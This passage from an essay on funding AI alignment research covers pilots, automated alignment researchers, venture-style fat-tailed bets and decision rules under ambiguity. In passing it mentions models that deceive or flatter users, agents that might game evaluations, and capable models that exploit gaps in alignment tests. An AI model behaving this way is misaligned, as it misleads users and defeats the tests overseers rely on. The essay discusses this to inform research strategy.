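A pilot can also finish promptly and reveal little. Suppose a pilot on one framing succeeds 90% of the time if that framing is right and 70% if its rival is right. Running it and then dividing the $80 million as well as possible gives a 64.4% chance of overall success, barely above the 63.2% from the fixed split. A promising result is likely under either framing, so it is weak evidence for the one tested, though it would impress most committees.

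Alignment tests often can't show whether we are in Adversaria or Basinland. A method might pass every test on today's models in both worlds, then keep working in Basinland but fail in Adversaria on a model capable enough to exploit its gaps. Bowkis and colleagues explain that researchers can't safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. They call this judgement a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they put deciding which research directions deserve resources in the same category. Physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, for much of the nineteenth century, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get the chance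 to correct a mistake this way, because the first clear evidence of it could be a misaligned system already in use.

A funder can still make the pilot more informative by asking each side beforehand which results it would consider unlikely if its own framing were right.

The two-stage example also assumes that the funder can always expand either framing later. But a framing's experts may move to other work when its funding ends, which is why B received a $3 million grant in the example with start-up costs. A signal that is 75% accurate is wrong one time in four, and the funder may discover the error only when nobody is left to hire. The best plan gives the disfavoured framing another $13 million even without counting this loss. Including the loss would justify giving more, at least until a second, independent signal confirms the first.

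A funder who holds all the money until the evidence is clearer may also find that the research it then wants to fund needs specialists whom nobody has trained.

### What automated research does to lead times

AI systems may now be shortening some research lead times. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the task of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents closed 97% of it within five days, for about $18,000. The result didn't carry over to Anthropic's production training, where one of the agents' best ideas produced an improvement too small to distinguish from noise.

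*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this to ten known failures, including deception and flattery of users. Five agents worked on each failure for up to two days, proposing training methods and testing them in runs of about 30 minutes. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score, and the gains held on a test the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, and the agents overtook the best of these ideas after about six hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

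The agents also worked on a partly trained version of a leading commercial model. In about 60 hours they closed 65% of its safety gap on the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is better evidence of practical use than the earlier study, though Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only failures researchers already know how to measure.

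That condition matters to a funder choosing between framings. The agents improved by trying hundreds of ideas and scoring each one, which they can't do for a failure that has no test. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works for days at a time, which would make each experiment long and expensive. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities.

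Bowkis and colleagues count proving a mathematical result as a task with clear criteria, so agents could speed up a theoretical agenda, and not only experiments, once somebody has stated the theorem. Deciding whether a formal definition of corrigibility captures what people want from a correctable AI still takes judgement. Faster experiments might help with judgement too. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated empirical researchers could do a huge amount of work on methods for evaluating research, including ways to supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to check.

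Automation also brings the deadline closer, since the same systems speed up capabilities research. The next table uses the three-year and eight-year agendas again and assumes that AI doubles the speed of whatever it affects. When it affects the deadline, one calendar year carries as much risk as two years would without it.

| What AI speeds up | Three-year agenda | Eight-year agenda |
|---|---|---|
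| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Both agendas, but not the deadline | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Both agendas and the deadline | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| The three-year agenda and the deadline | 0.28 | 0.09 |

If everything doubles in speed, nothing changes. If only alignment research gets faster, the slow agenda gains more, because halving its lead time saves four years, compared with one and a half for the faster one. The 2026 evidence makes the last row plausible, where a well-specified agenda keeps pace with capabilities while a conceptual one falls behind. Even then, the best split of $100 million gives the slow agenda about $22 million.

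A funder can try to move the slow agenda out of that row. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work against without gaming them. Paying people to turn a vague question into one with a checkable answer could therefore shorten an agenda's lead time more than paying for experiments would. Some well-specified experiments might also be worth postponing if agents will soon do them for a few dollars an hour. Few people can do the conceptual work, and training more takes a long time, so funding for it has to come first.

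## Fat-tailed payoffs and the venture-capital model

A project that tries to turn a vague question into a checkable one will usually fail, but a success could transform a research agenda. Venture capitalists have long divided their money among unlikely bets like this. Most of their investments in young companies lose money, and a few pay for the rest. Some philanthropists think research grants work the same way, and AI safety funders have begun to copy how venture funds operate.

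### Returns in venture capital

Payoffs are fat-tailed when rare successes account for most of the total value. Among a hundred startup investments, for example, the best one can be worth more than the other 99 together. Human height isn't fat-tailed, since the tallest of a hundred people adds only slightly more to their combined height than anyone else does.

*The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) describes data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. Almost two-thirds returned less than the money invested, and about 4% returned more than ten times that amount. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examines US startups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times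 the investment produced about half of all gross returns. One of the successes was Google, in which the venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in 1999. When Sequoia sold its stake in 2005, it had received 320 times the amount invested.

*Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) fits a power law to data like these. The fit implies that an investment returns more than x times the stake with probability

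(0.35/x)^1.05

which is 33% for x = 1, 3% for x = 10 and 0.3% for x = 100. A return ten times as large is therefore only about eleven times as rare. The formula is wrong at the low end, where it has every investment returning at least 35% of the stake. In reality most losing investments return nothing.

Average returns can mislead too, because successful companies are easier to observe than failed ones. When the economist John Cochrane corrected for this selection bias, his estimate of the mean return fell from 698% to 59%.

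Othman (2019) concludes from deals on AngelList, a platform for startup investing, that an investor who misses the best early deal will eventually do worse than one who blindly backs every credible deal. AngelList benefits when investors make more deals, but the conclusion follows from the distribution of returns if nobody can pick the best deal in advance.

### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky brought this way of thinking to philanthropy in 2016, when he committed the Open Philanthropy Project, now Coefficient Giving, to what he called hits-based giving. A risk-neutral funder should be indifferent between a grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths and one of the same size with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy resembles the second grant. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming in poor countries,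 which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research behind the combined contraceptive pill. By one historian's account, she was the only funder of that research.

He concluded that a funder looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because ideas with both usually have funding already. He also wanted few people to make each decision, because a compromise among many people is likely to be defensible but unlikely to be exceptional.

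This history has the selection bias that Cochrane corrected for. Rockefeller's and McCormick's gifts are famous because the projects worked, and these examples don't show how many similar gifts achieved nothing. *How many hits does hits based giving get* later proposed a study to find out.

### Whether alignment research has fat tails

Nobody has measured the value of a large sample of alignment results, so the evidence is indirect. Citations are the easiest thing to count. In most sciences a small share of papers collects a large share of the citations, and alignment is probably similar. But researchers cite papers partly because other researchers already have, so two papers of similar value can have very different counts.

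A few organisations have grown large from small grants. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving points to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It was a side project run by students when it received $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety or security. These figures don't measure how much the alumni have done to solve alignment, and Berger chose the example because it went well.

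The researchers who in 2022 urged the field to diversify also gave a theoretical reason to expect fat tails. They thought a research project's impact, like safety itself, depends on factors that multiply together, such as time, computing power, good collaborators and a sense of which problems are worth working on.

Suppose six such factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 3. If impact were the sum of the factors, the best 11% of projects would produce 15% of the total, but if impact is the product, they produce 53%. The researchers added that early success attracts money and collaborators, which widens the gap further.

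Fat tails could arise this way, but this does not establish that they do. Whether payoffs are fat-tailed may also depend on the framing. In Basinland, a funder might get steady value from many modest results, whereas in Adversaria nearly all the value would come from the rare agenda that succeeds completely.

### How many bets a funder needs

Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Picking Winners*, cite a success rate of roughly 2% for early-stage venture investments. Nobody knows the rate for alignment grants, so the 2% here is another stipulation. If n independent bets each have a chance p of being a hit, the chance of at least one hit is

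1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of bets, with a 2% chance each | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 35 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% |

The number of bets needed for an even chance of at least one hit depends heavily on p, the chance that each bet succeeds. It is 7 if p is 10% and 69 if p is 1%.

The two right-hand columns grow differently. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) finds the same pattern for unicorns, startups worth at least $1 billion. As a portfolio grows, the expected number of unicorns rises roughly linearly, while each extra investment reduces the chance of having none by less. An investor can keep the profits from every unicorn, so the second hundred bets are worth as much as the first. A funder who needs only one solution gets much less from the second hundred, which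 raise the chance of success from 87% to 98%.

Markowitz's investor, by contrast, buys many shares to bring the result closer to the average. A funder of long shots wants to get away from the average result of a single bet, which is close to failure. If the result scores 1 when at least one bet succeeds and 0 when none does, one bet with a 2% chance has a variance of only 0.02, while 35 such independent bets together have a variance of 0.25, the highest possible. The funder should still prefer the 35, because they make at least one success more likely. Kerr and colleagues describe a venture firm as conducting a "portfolio of tests", in contrast to a mutual fund, which holds many stocks so that their ups and downs cancel out.

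When the budget is fixed, more bets also mean smaller bets. A funder with $100 million could make a hundred grants of $1 million or ten of $10 million. If each small grant has a 2% chance of succeeding, the large ones are better if each has more than about an 18% chance. Where a group needs several million dollars before it can produce anything, ten large grants could easily be the better choice.

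### What correlation does to the count

The figures in the table assume independent bets, but grants within one framing aren't independent. In the earlier example, framing A has a 60% chance of being right. Suppose each $1 million grant has a 2% chance of solving the problem if its framing is right, and none otherwise. Then the probability that at least one of x grants in the right framing solves the problem is 1 − 0.98ˣ, which is almost the same as the earlier formula, 1 − exp(−x/50).

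Each grant in A therefore has a 1.2% overall chance of a hit. A hundred independent grants with that chance would produce at least one hit 70% of the time, but a hundred grants in A do so only 52% of the time, because they all fail if A is wrong. As before, moving a third of the money to B raises the figure to 59%.

Liang and colleagues found a similar effect in venture capital. They used the outcomes of 9,255 deals to estimate how strongly success is correlated among startups with similar founders, locations and markets, and then simulated portfolios. A simulated portfolio of 20 deals spread across markets averaged 2.4 successes with or without correlation. But correlation lowered the chance of at least one success from 92% to 79%, and raised the chance of ten or more from 0.01% to 2.5%. They assumed success rates of 5% to 20%, well above the real 2%, so the direction of these changes is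 more reliable than their size.

An investor might accept that trade, since ten winners are worth far more than one. But for a funder who needs only one solution, the extra chance of ten does little to make up for the higher chance of none.

### Small first grants and larger ones later

Venture firms make small early investments, put more money into the companies that do well and stop funding the rest. Coefficient Giving adopted much of this model in September 2026 when it launched Project Tailwind, its call for founders of new AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three funding bands with names borrowed from venture capital. The last column of the table shows what a hundred grants in each band would cost.

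| Band | Size of grant | Period | Cost of 100 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed, to develop an idea and build a team | $200,000 to $2M | 9 to 18 months | $20M to $200M |
| Seed, to launch and grow an organisation | $2M to $20M | 18 to 36 months | $200M to $2B |
| Scale, for exceptional founders or organisations with a strong record | $20M to over $200M | Unspecified | At least $2B |

Even Coefficient, which expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, could make a hundred such bets only in the pre-seed band or the cheaper part of the seed band. Most pre-seed grants pay for planning and testing an idea, so they count as real chances of a hit only if the promising ones then get much more money. Coefficient wants founders whose work is going well after three months to apply for seed funding, even if their first grant hasn't run out.

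Coefficient Giving also looks for founders itself. Its *Project Tailwind* page mentions talent scouts, a bounty for referring successful founders, and pitch days. Applicants who pass the first stage have a short meeting with staff, who aim to decide quickly. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead grantmaker, which is close to what Karnofsky recommended. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute.

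The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a cheaper version. According to Manifund, around 40 people each have about $400,000 to $500,000 to give away in quick "Speculation Grants", which guarantee recipients a place in the fund's next main round. Forty people deciding separately are less likely than one committee to repeat the same mistake, if they don't all share one view of alignment. Tailwind's published list of wanted initiatives could have the opposite effect by drawing founders towards Coefficient's own ideas, though Coefficient invites them to propose better ones.

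### No prices and no exits

A venture investor eventually learns what a company is worth, when it is sold, goes public or goes bankrupt. Alignment has no agreed sign of success. Coefficient warns Tailwind's founders that a nonprofit can't point to growing revenue as evidence that its work is succeeding, that a company's revenue may not track the impact they care about, and that avoiding a catastrophe is nearly impossible to measure.

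Investors also choose what price to pay. An article from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investors, explains that the entry price determines how large a share of the company they own, and so scales every later return. A grantmaker buys no share, so a success gives it no money for the next grant. Manifund reports that when Coefficient does invest in AI companies, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds.

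Outsiders have even less information for judging a funder's rate of return, which depends on what it spent as well as what it achieved. Halcyon Futures, for example, is one of the named backers of UK AISI's Alignment Project, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, but Manifund could find no published figure for what each gave.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that venture investors also must act before they know the outcome. Sequoia waited six years to sell its Google shares, and investors make most follow-on decisions long before a sale. Alignment funders have early signs too, such as whether developers adopt a method and whether hostile researchers can break it.

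These signs are useful, but what looks like a hit to someone who believes in Basinland may look like false confidence to a believer in Adversaria. If a funder spreads its first grants across both framings and then asks a committee of Basinland supporters to choose which ones to expand, nearly all the large grants will go to Basinland. The funder could avoid this by agreeing with each side in advance on what would count as progress.

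### Research that does harm

A failed startup investment loses only the money invested, but an alignment grant can also do harm if it speeds up the development of dangerous AI or persuades people that an unsafe system is safe.

The 2022 researchers gave an example from image recognition. Methods that make a model better at noticing unusual inputs, which is useful for safety, also tend to make it better at recognising images in general. A project can therefore report progress on safety when it has mostly built a more capable model. Truthfulness raises the same difficulty, because it combines honesty with accuracy, and a more accurate model is a more capable one. The researchers advised measuring a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety, and looking for safety gains that the capability gains don't explain.

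Making many bets also makes harm more likely. If each grant has a 1% chance of doing serious harm, a hundred independent grants have a 63% chance of doing it at least once. Suppose each harmful result lowers the final chance of success by a fifth. A grant then costs 0.2% of that chance on average, and n grants succeed with probability

(1 − 0.98ⁿ) × 0.998ⁿ

This rises to about 72% at around 119 grants and then falls. With 200 grants it is 66%, compared with 98% if none of them could do harm. Even a funder with unlimited money should therefore stop at some point, and Othman's advice to back every credible deal could be dangerous for a grantmaker. Screening that halves the chance of harm would raise the best achievable result from 72% to 82%, with about 151 grants.

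One reply is that AI companies already spend so much on capabilities that a small grant can barely speed them up. This is plausible for most projects, though a single good idea can be worth a lot of computing power. The reply is weaker against the worry about false assurance, since companies and governments may rely on safety research precisely because independent researchers produced it.

Another reply is that funders can look for harm before they pay. Karnofsky recommended considering the worst plausible result of a grant as well as the best, and taking more care where the worst is bad. In 2026 the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose balance of benefit and harm was in dispute. Such a panel can catch a project that obviously advances capabilities. But when its members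 disagree about which framing is right, they will also disagree about which assurances are false, so the panel will struggle to identify projects that give false assurance.

### A ceiling on success

The profits from a startup have no obvious limit, whereas the chance of avoiding a catastrophe can't go above 100%. Venture returns are limited in practice, though, so the contrast is smaller than it seems. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* reports that the largest returns over two decades ranged from 50 to 1,000 times the stake. Under the power law given earlier, the expected return is about 7.4 times the stake with no limit, 2.6 times with a limit of 1,000 times, and 1.9 times with a limit of 50. Nearly two-thirds of the unlimited average comes from returns above 1,000 times the stake.

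The potential value of alignment work is also very high compared with the cost of a grant. A $250,000 project that made a catastrophe even one percentage point less likely would be worth far more than most funders' entire budgets. Grant payoffs can therefore still be fat-tailed when the chance of success is low.

The ceiling matters more after a success. A venture fund with one huge winner has just as much reason as before to look for another. By contrast, once one of A's agendas has produced a method that will succeed if A is right, further grants to A can add almost nothing. The next grants should go to B, however impressive A's record looks.

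## Decision rules when the probabilities are unknown

To decide whether the next grant should go to A or B, a funder needs to know how likely each framing is to be right. The examples so far have assumed these probabilities, such as 60% for A. A real funder who said 60% might admit that they could as easily have said 40% or 75%. Decision theorists use the term ambiguity for situations where the probabilities themselves are unknown, and they have proposed several rules for choosing under it.

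### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked people to imagine two urns that each hold 100 red and black balls. One urn has exactly 50 of each colour. The other could have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A person bets on a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people didn't care which colour they bet on, but they preferred to draw from the urn with the known mixture, whether they were betting on red or on black. No assignment of probabilities to the two colours can explain both preferences, because if red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, black must have more.

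These choices conflict with the standard theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a rational person acts as if they had assigned a probability to every event and then maximised expected utility. Ellsberg reported that after he explained the conflict, a number of thoughtful respondents still wanted to keep their choices, including Savage himself "when last tested by me".

Ellsberg thought that people were reacting to the quality of their information as well as to the odds. He expected ambiguity where information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting, and where people's expectations differ widely, as with the results of research and development. The probability that an alignment framing is right fits his description well, because nobody has a record of past cases and researchers who have read the same experiments disagree about Adversaria and Basinland. Ambiguity falls short of complete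 ignorance, so a funder who can't defend an estimate of 60% may still be comfortable saying that the probability is between 30% and 80%.

### Four rules

Suppose that exactly one of two framings, A and B, is right, and that A is right with probability p. If a plan succeeds with probability S_A when A is right and S_B when B is right, its overall chance of success is

V(p) = p × S_A + (1 − p) × S_B

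The funder knows only that p lies within some range. Each rule turns the resulting range of values for V(p) into a choice.

Maxmin expected utility judges a plan by its worst value in the range and picks the plan for which that value is highest:

maximise, over plans, the minimum of V(p)

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions must choose by maxmin expected utility. The distinctive condition is that someone who is indifferent between two gambles must consider any mixture of them at least as good as either.

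The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, is less extreme. The funder gives each possible value of p a weight and chooses the plan with the highest weighted average of

φ(V(p))

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the funder just maximises expected value. If φ flattens out as V rises, the funder dislikes plans whose chance of success depends heavily on p. Suppose p is either 0.3 or 0.8, with equal weight, and φ is the square root. With $100 million and k = $50 million, spending everything on A succeeds 25.9% of the time in one case and 69.2% in the other, an average of 47.6%. The square root makes this plan only as attractive as a certain 45.0%. As φ bends more sharply, the rule approaches maxmin.

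Minimax regret is a rule that Savage discussed as an alternative to his own theory. Regret is the gap between what a choice achieved and what the best choice would have achieved. If V*(p) is the highest chance of success that any plan could reach at a given p, the rule is to

minimise, over plans, the maximum of V*(p) − V(p)

Robust satisficing starts from a result that would be good enough. As Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, define it, the decision-maker looks for the option that produces a good enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances. For the funder, with a threshold t, this means

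maximise, over plans, the share of the range in which V(p) is at least t

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation recommend criteria of this kind as part of a method called robust decision making. Analysts simulate each policy in many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it does badly. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes a climate study that compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, and both together across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The study found the combined policy preferable if high climate damage and departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely.

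An alignment funder could vary k in the same way, and might learn more from that than from varying p. An equal split of $100 million between A and B has a 92% chance of success if k is $20 million and a 28% chance if k is $150 million, whatever p is.

### Splitting $100 million between two framings

Take a budget of $100 million, k = $50 million and a range for p from 0.3 to 0.8, all stipulated as before.

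| Plan | Success if p = 0.3 | Success if p = 0.8 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50M on A, $50M on B (maxmin) | 63.2% | 63.2% | 7.4 points |
| $55M on A, $45M on B (expected value at the midpoint, p = 0.55) | 61.5% | 65.2% | 5.3 points |
| $56M on A, $44M on B (minimax regret) | 61.2% | 65.5% | 5.0 points |
| Everything on A | 25.9% | 69.2% | 40.3 points |

The equal split succeeds 63.2% of the time whichever framing is right, so its success rate doesn't depend on p. Any other split succeeds less often than that at one end of p's range, so a funder who uses maxmin chooses the equal split.

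The equal split falls further short of the best plan when p is high. If p is 0.8, the best plan puts $85 million into A and succeeds 70.6% of the time, 7.4 points more often than the equal split. If p is 0.3, the best plan succeeds 66.3% of the time, only 3.1 points more often. Minimax regret moves money towards A until the two regrets are equal, at about 5.0 points each. With equal weight on 0.3 and 0.8, the smooth model gives a split between the first two rows, depending on the curvature of φ.

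Robust satisficing gives different answers depending on what counts as good enough. If the threshold is a 60% chance of success, every plan that gives A between about $44 million and $59 million passes for every p in the range. If the threshold is 65%, no plan passes for every p. The plan that passes over the widest range of p gives A $66 million, but it passes only if p is above about 0.65, so choosing it is a bet on A.

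Measuring which plan passes "most widely" also brings in an assumption the rule was supposed to avoid. It gives the values of p between 0.3 and 0.4 the same weight as those between 0.7 and 0.8, as if the funder thought them equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad take this objection seriously, because someone who can weigh the probabilities against one another can average them into a single probability. They reply that the measure needn't express likelihood if no single value in the range is the correct one. But they aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, and they note that supporters of robust decision making often call the probabilities unknown, which suggests that one of them is correct.

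### Where the range comes from

The rules that use only the ends of the range give similar results in this case, partly because a probability of 0.5 is near the middle of the range. Their results differ more when the range is 0.6 to 0.9.

| Rule | A / B if p is between 0.3 and 0.8 | A / B if p is between 0.6 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | $50M / $50M | $60M / $40M |
| Expected value at the midpoint | $55M / $45M | $77M / $23M |
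| Minimax regret | $56M / $44M | $80M / $20M |

Changing the range moves A's share by $10 million under maxmin and by $24 million under minimax regret. Changing the rule moves it by only $6 million in the first range. Choosing the range therefore deserves more of a funder's time than choosing the rule.

Maxmin ignores most of what the range contains. It splits the money equally whenever the range includes 0.5, so a funder who puts p between 0.01 and 0.51 divides the money the same way as one who puts it between 0.49 and 0.99. When the range lies entirely above 0.5, only its lower end matters. Minimax regret responds to both ends. If the first range ran up to 0.95 instead of 0.8, a maxmin funder would still split the money equally, but a funder using minimax regret would raise A's share from $56 million to $66 million, because the best plan at p = 0.95 gives A the whole $100 million and succeeds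 82.1% of the time. With $66 million going to A, the regret is about 10 points at either end of the range.

A natural way to set the range is to ask several experts and take their lowest and highest answers. One expert with an extreme opinion can then determine the allocation. Leaving out extreme answers would prevent this, but somebody has to decide which answers are extreme. Klibanoff and colleagues also point out that maxmin cannot distinguish a funder who has little evidence from one who is cautious by temperament, since either may have a wide range. They designed their own model to separate the two, with the weights on p expressing beliefs and φ expressing the attitude to ambiguity. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, uses thought experiments to question whether they succeeded.

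As a compromise, Ellsberg proposed averaging a plan's best-guess value and its worst value, with more weight on the best guess the more confident a person is in it. Suppose the funder's best guess of the probability is 0.55, within the range from 0.3 to 0.8. The equal split remains the best plan until the best guess gets more than 80% of the weight, so a funder with moderate confidence in a best guess near even odds would still split the money equally.

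Some conclusions need no decision rule. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative for every probability in the range. For every p between 0.3 and 0.8, giving A $85 million and B $15 million is better than giving A everything, so a funder can reject spending everything on A without settling any of the disputes above. The same test rules out giving A less than about $29 million. Every split in between is best for some p in the range.

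### When caution means a single safe option

A funder who dislikes ambiguity doesn't always diversify. Suppose B isn't available, and the funder must spend the whole $100 million on A or on a familiar agenda that everyone agrees has a 40% chance of success. A has a 25.9% chance if p is 0.3 and a 69.2% chance if p is 0.8. A maxmin funder chooses the familiar agenda, because 40% is better than A's worst case of 25.9%. A minimax-regret funder chooses A, because the familiar agenda could turn out 29 points worse than A, and A at most 14 points worse than the familiar agenda. A funder who maximises expected value at the midpoint, where p is 0.55, also chooses A, which then has a 47.6% chance.

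Ellsberg noticed that his own rule favours current strategies with known risks over innovations whose results are ambiguous, and he added that people's confidence in the familiar option may be self-deceptive. An alignment funder who worries about ambiguity could end up paying for whatever has the longest track record, even if that record comes from models much weaker than the ones that matter.

If B is available again, the equal split gives 63.2% for certain, better than the safe agenda. A cautious funder spreads money when one bet hedges the other, because the combination has known odds, while neither bet does alone.

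Work that is useful under both framings competes with this combination. Suppose such an agenda could solve the problem whichever framing is right, independently of the work on A and B, and the funder can divide the money freely. If p could be 0.5, a maxmin funder should give the agenda everything when its k is below $100 million, twice the k for A or B, and nothing when its k is higher. So a small disagreement about the cost of interpretability, for example, could determine whether a cautious funder backs both rival framings or neither.

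### Changing plans and refusing information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that choices like those in Ellsberg's experiment look reasonable only because the person decides once. If the person learns something along the way, the same aversion to ambiguity leads to behaviour that most economists would call absurd.

In Ellsberg's second example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. A bet on "black or yellow" wins $100 with a known probability of 2/3, whereas a bet on "red or yellow" could have a probability as low as 1/3. A maxmin bettor therefore chooses "black or yellow". If somebody then draws the ball and announces that it isn't yellow, the bettor wants to switch to red, because red now has at least a 1/3 chance, while black might have none if the urn contains no black balls. If the ball had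 been yellow, both bets would have won.

A bettor who foresees this knows that hearing the announcement will make them switch from the bet worth $67 to one that, as things look now, might be worth only $33. They would pay up to $33 not to hear it. In the funder's case, the colours correspond to framings A, B and C, and the announcement to a free pilot that settles whether C is right. If one package of grants covers A and C and another covers B and C, a maxmin funder might turn the pilot down. An expected-value funder never has reason to refuse free information, because they can always ignore it.

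The funder could instead stick to the original plan. But then the choice between A and B depends on what each package would have paid for if C had been right, even though everyone now knows C is wrong. Al-Najjar and Weinstein turn this into a sunk-cost example, in which money already spent affects a later decision to which it is irrelevant.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these results reflect basic trade-offs that arise under ambiguity. A person who expects to change their mind may have good reason to avoid whatever would change it. This is fair for an individual, but it's a poor policy for a research funder, whose main advantage over a one-off bettor is the chance to learn. A funder who uses maxmin should at least check whether the rule leads them to avoid a test.

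Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that the urn choices come from habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it, so caution is sensible, and people stay cautious in experiments where nobody can rig anything. Nobody can rig which framing of alignment is right either, but much of a funder's evidence comes from people who want a grant, and caution is easier to defend when applicants can influence the probabilities.

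### Which plans and framings are on the list

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude minimax regret from their critique. The difficulty with minimax regret is that the ranking of two plans can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose a committee considers only fixed proposals, with p again between 0.3 and 0.8.

| Proposal (A / B) | Success if p = 0.3 | Success if p = 0.8 | Worst regret, first two proposals only | Worst regret, all three |
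|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50M / $50M | 63.2% | 63.2% | 5.1 points | 7.2 points |
| $65M / $35M | 57.1% | 68.3% | 6.1 points | 6.1 points |
| $80M / $20M | 47.0% | 70.4% | Not considered | 16.2 points |

With only two proposals, the committee should choose the equal split. If the third is added, it should switch to $65 million for A, even though the new proposal comes last and nobody has learned anything about A or B. A supporter of A could exploit this by adding an extreme proposal.

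Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a strong reason to define "good enough" by a fixed threshold rather than by regret, the usual measure in work on robust decision making. They compare each probability in the range to a voter who approves of every plan that clears the threshold. Adding another plan then can't turn a losing plan into a winning one. They also argue that a catastrophe is bad whether or not anyone could have prevented it. If the best available plan had only a 5% chance of success, a plan with a 4% chance would have very low regret even though it would very likely fail.

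Even with a fixed threshold, the allocation depends on how the framings are listed. Suppose someone persuades the funder that B is really two framings, and that work on one is useless if the other is right. If the funder still puts A between 0.3 and 0.8 but doesn't know how to divide the rest, maxmin now gives each of the three framings a third of the money. A's share falls from $50 million to $33 million, although the funder has learned nothing new about A. An expected-value funder who gave A a probability of 0.55 and divided the rest equally would raise A's share from $55 million to $63 million, because B has become more expensive to cover. Supporters of a framing therefore have an incentive to describe it as several framings to a maxmin funder and as one to an expected-value funder. None of these rules allocates money to a framing that nobody has listed.

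### Whether the choice implies a probability anyway

A Bayesian, who thinks that people should express all their uncertainty as probabilities, can reply that the funder has implicitly chosen a probability. Under the earlier formula, the gap between the two budgets is k ln(p/(1 − p)), so anyone who sees the budgets can calculate p. A funder who was sure that p = 0.5 would split the money equally, and the minimax-regret split corresponds to p = 0.56. The Bayesian says that a funder who is going to act on a number would do better to choose it openly. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote on climate policy, accepts that the evidence doesn't settle every probability but advises policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values".

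Ellsberg imagined an exasperated Bayesian telling a cautious person who has a best guess at the probabilities, "don't fiddle around with it, use it." The cautious person replies that a best guess is fine for a bet of pennies, but that when the stakes are high it also makes sense to ask how bad things could reasonably get. Someone who follows this rule will tend to choose plans that don't depend much on a number they can't defend.

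The Bayesian is right about any single budget, but the implied probability can change from one budget to the next. Suppose progress in B now costs twice as much, so k is $100 million for B and still $50 million for A. The evidence about which framing is right hasn't changed, and the funder still puts p between 0.3 and 0.8. A maxmin funder now gives A $33 million and B $67 million, which makes the chance of success 48.7% under either framing. An expected-value funder would choose the same split if p were 1/3. The maxmin funder seemed to believe the odds were even, but now seems to believe B is twice as likely as A, only because B became more expensive.

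Choosing maxmin doesn't imply a belief about p, but here it gives up more at the top of the range than it gains at the bottom. An expected-value funder who uses the midpoint gives A $63 million and succeeds 43.1% of the time if p is 0.3 and 63.5% of the time if p is 0.8. That is 5.6 percentage points worse than the maxmin plan at 0.3 and 14.9 points better at 0.8. A funder who still prefers maxmin should be able to explain why 0.3 deserves so much more attention than 0.8.

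## Insurance against the funder's own misjudgment

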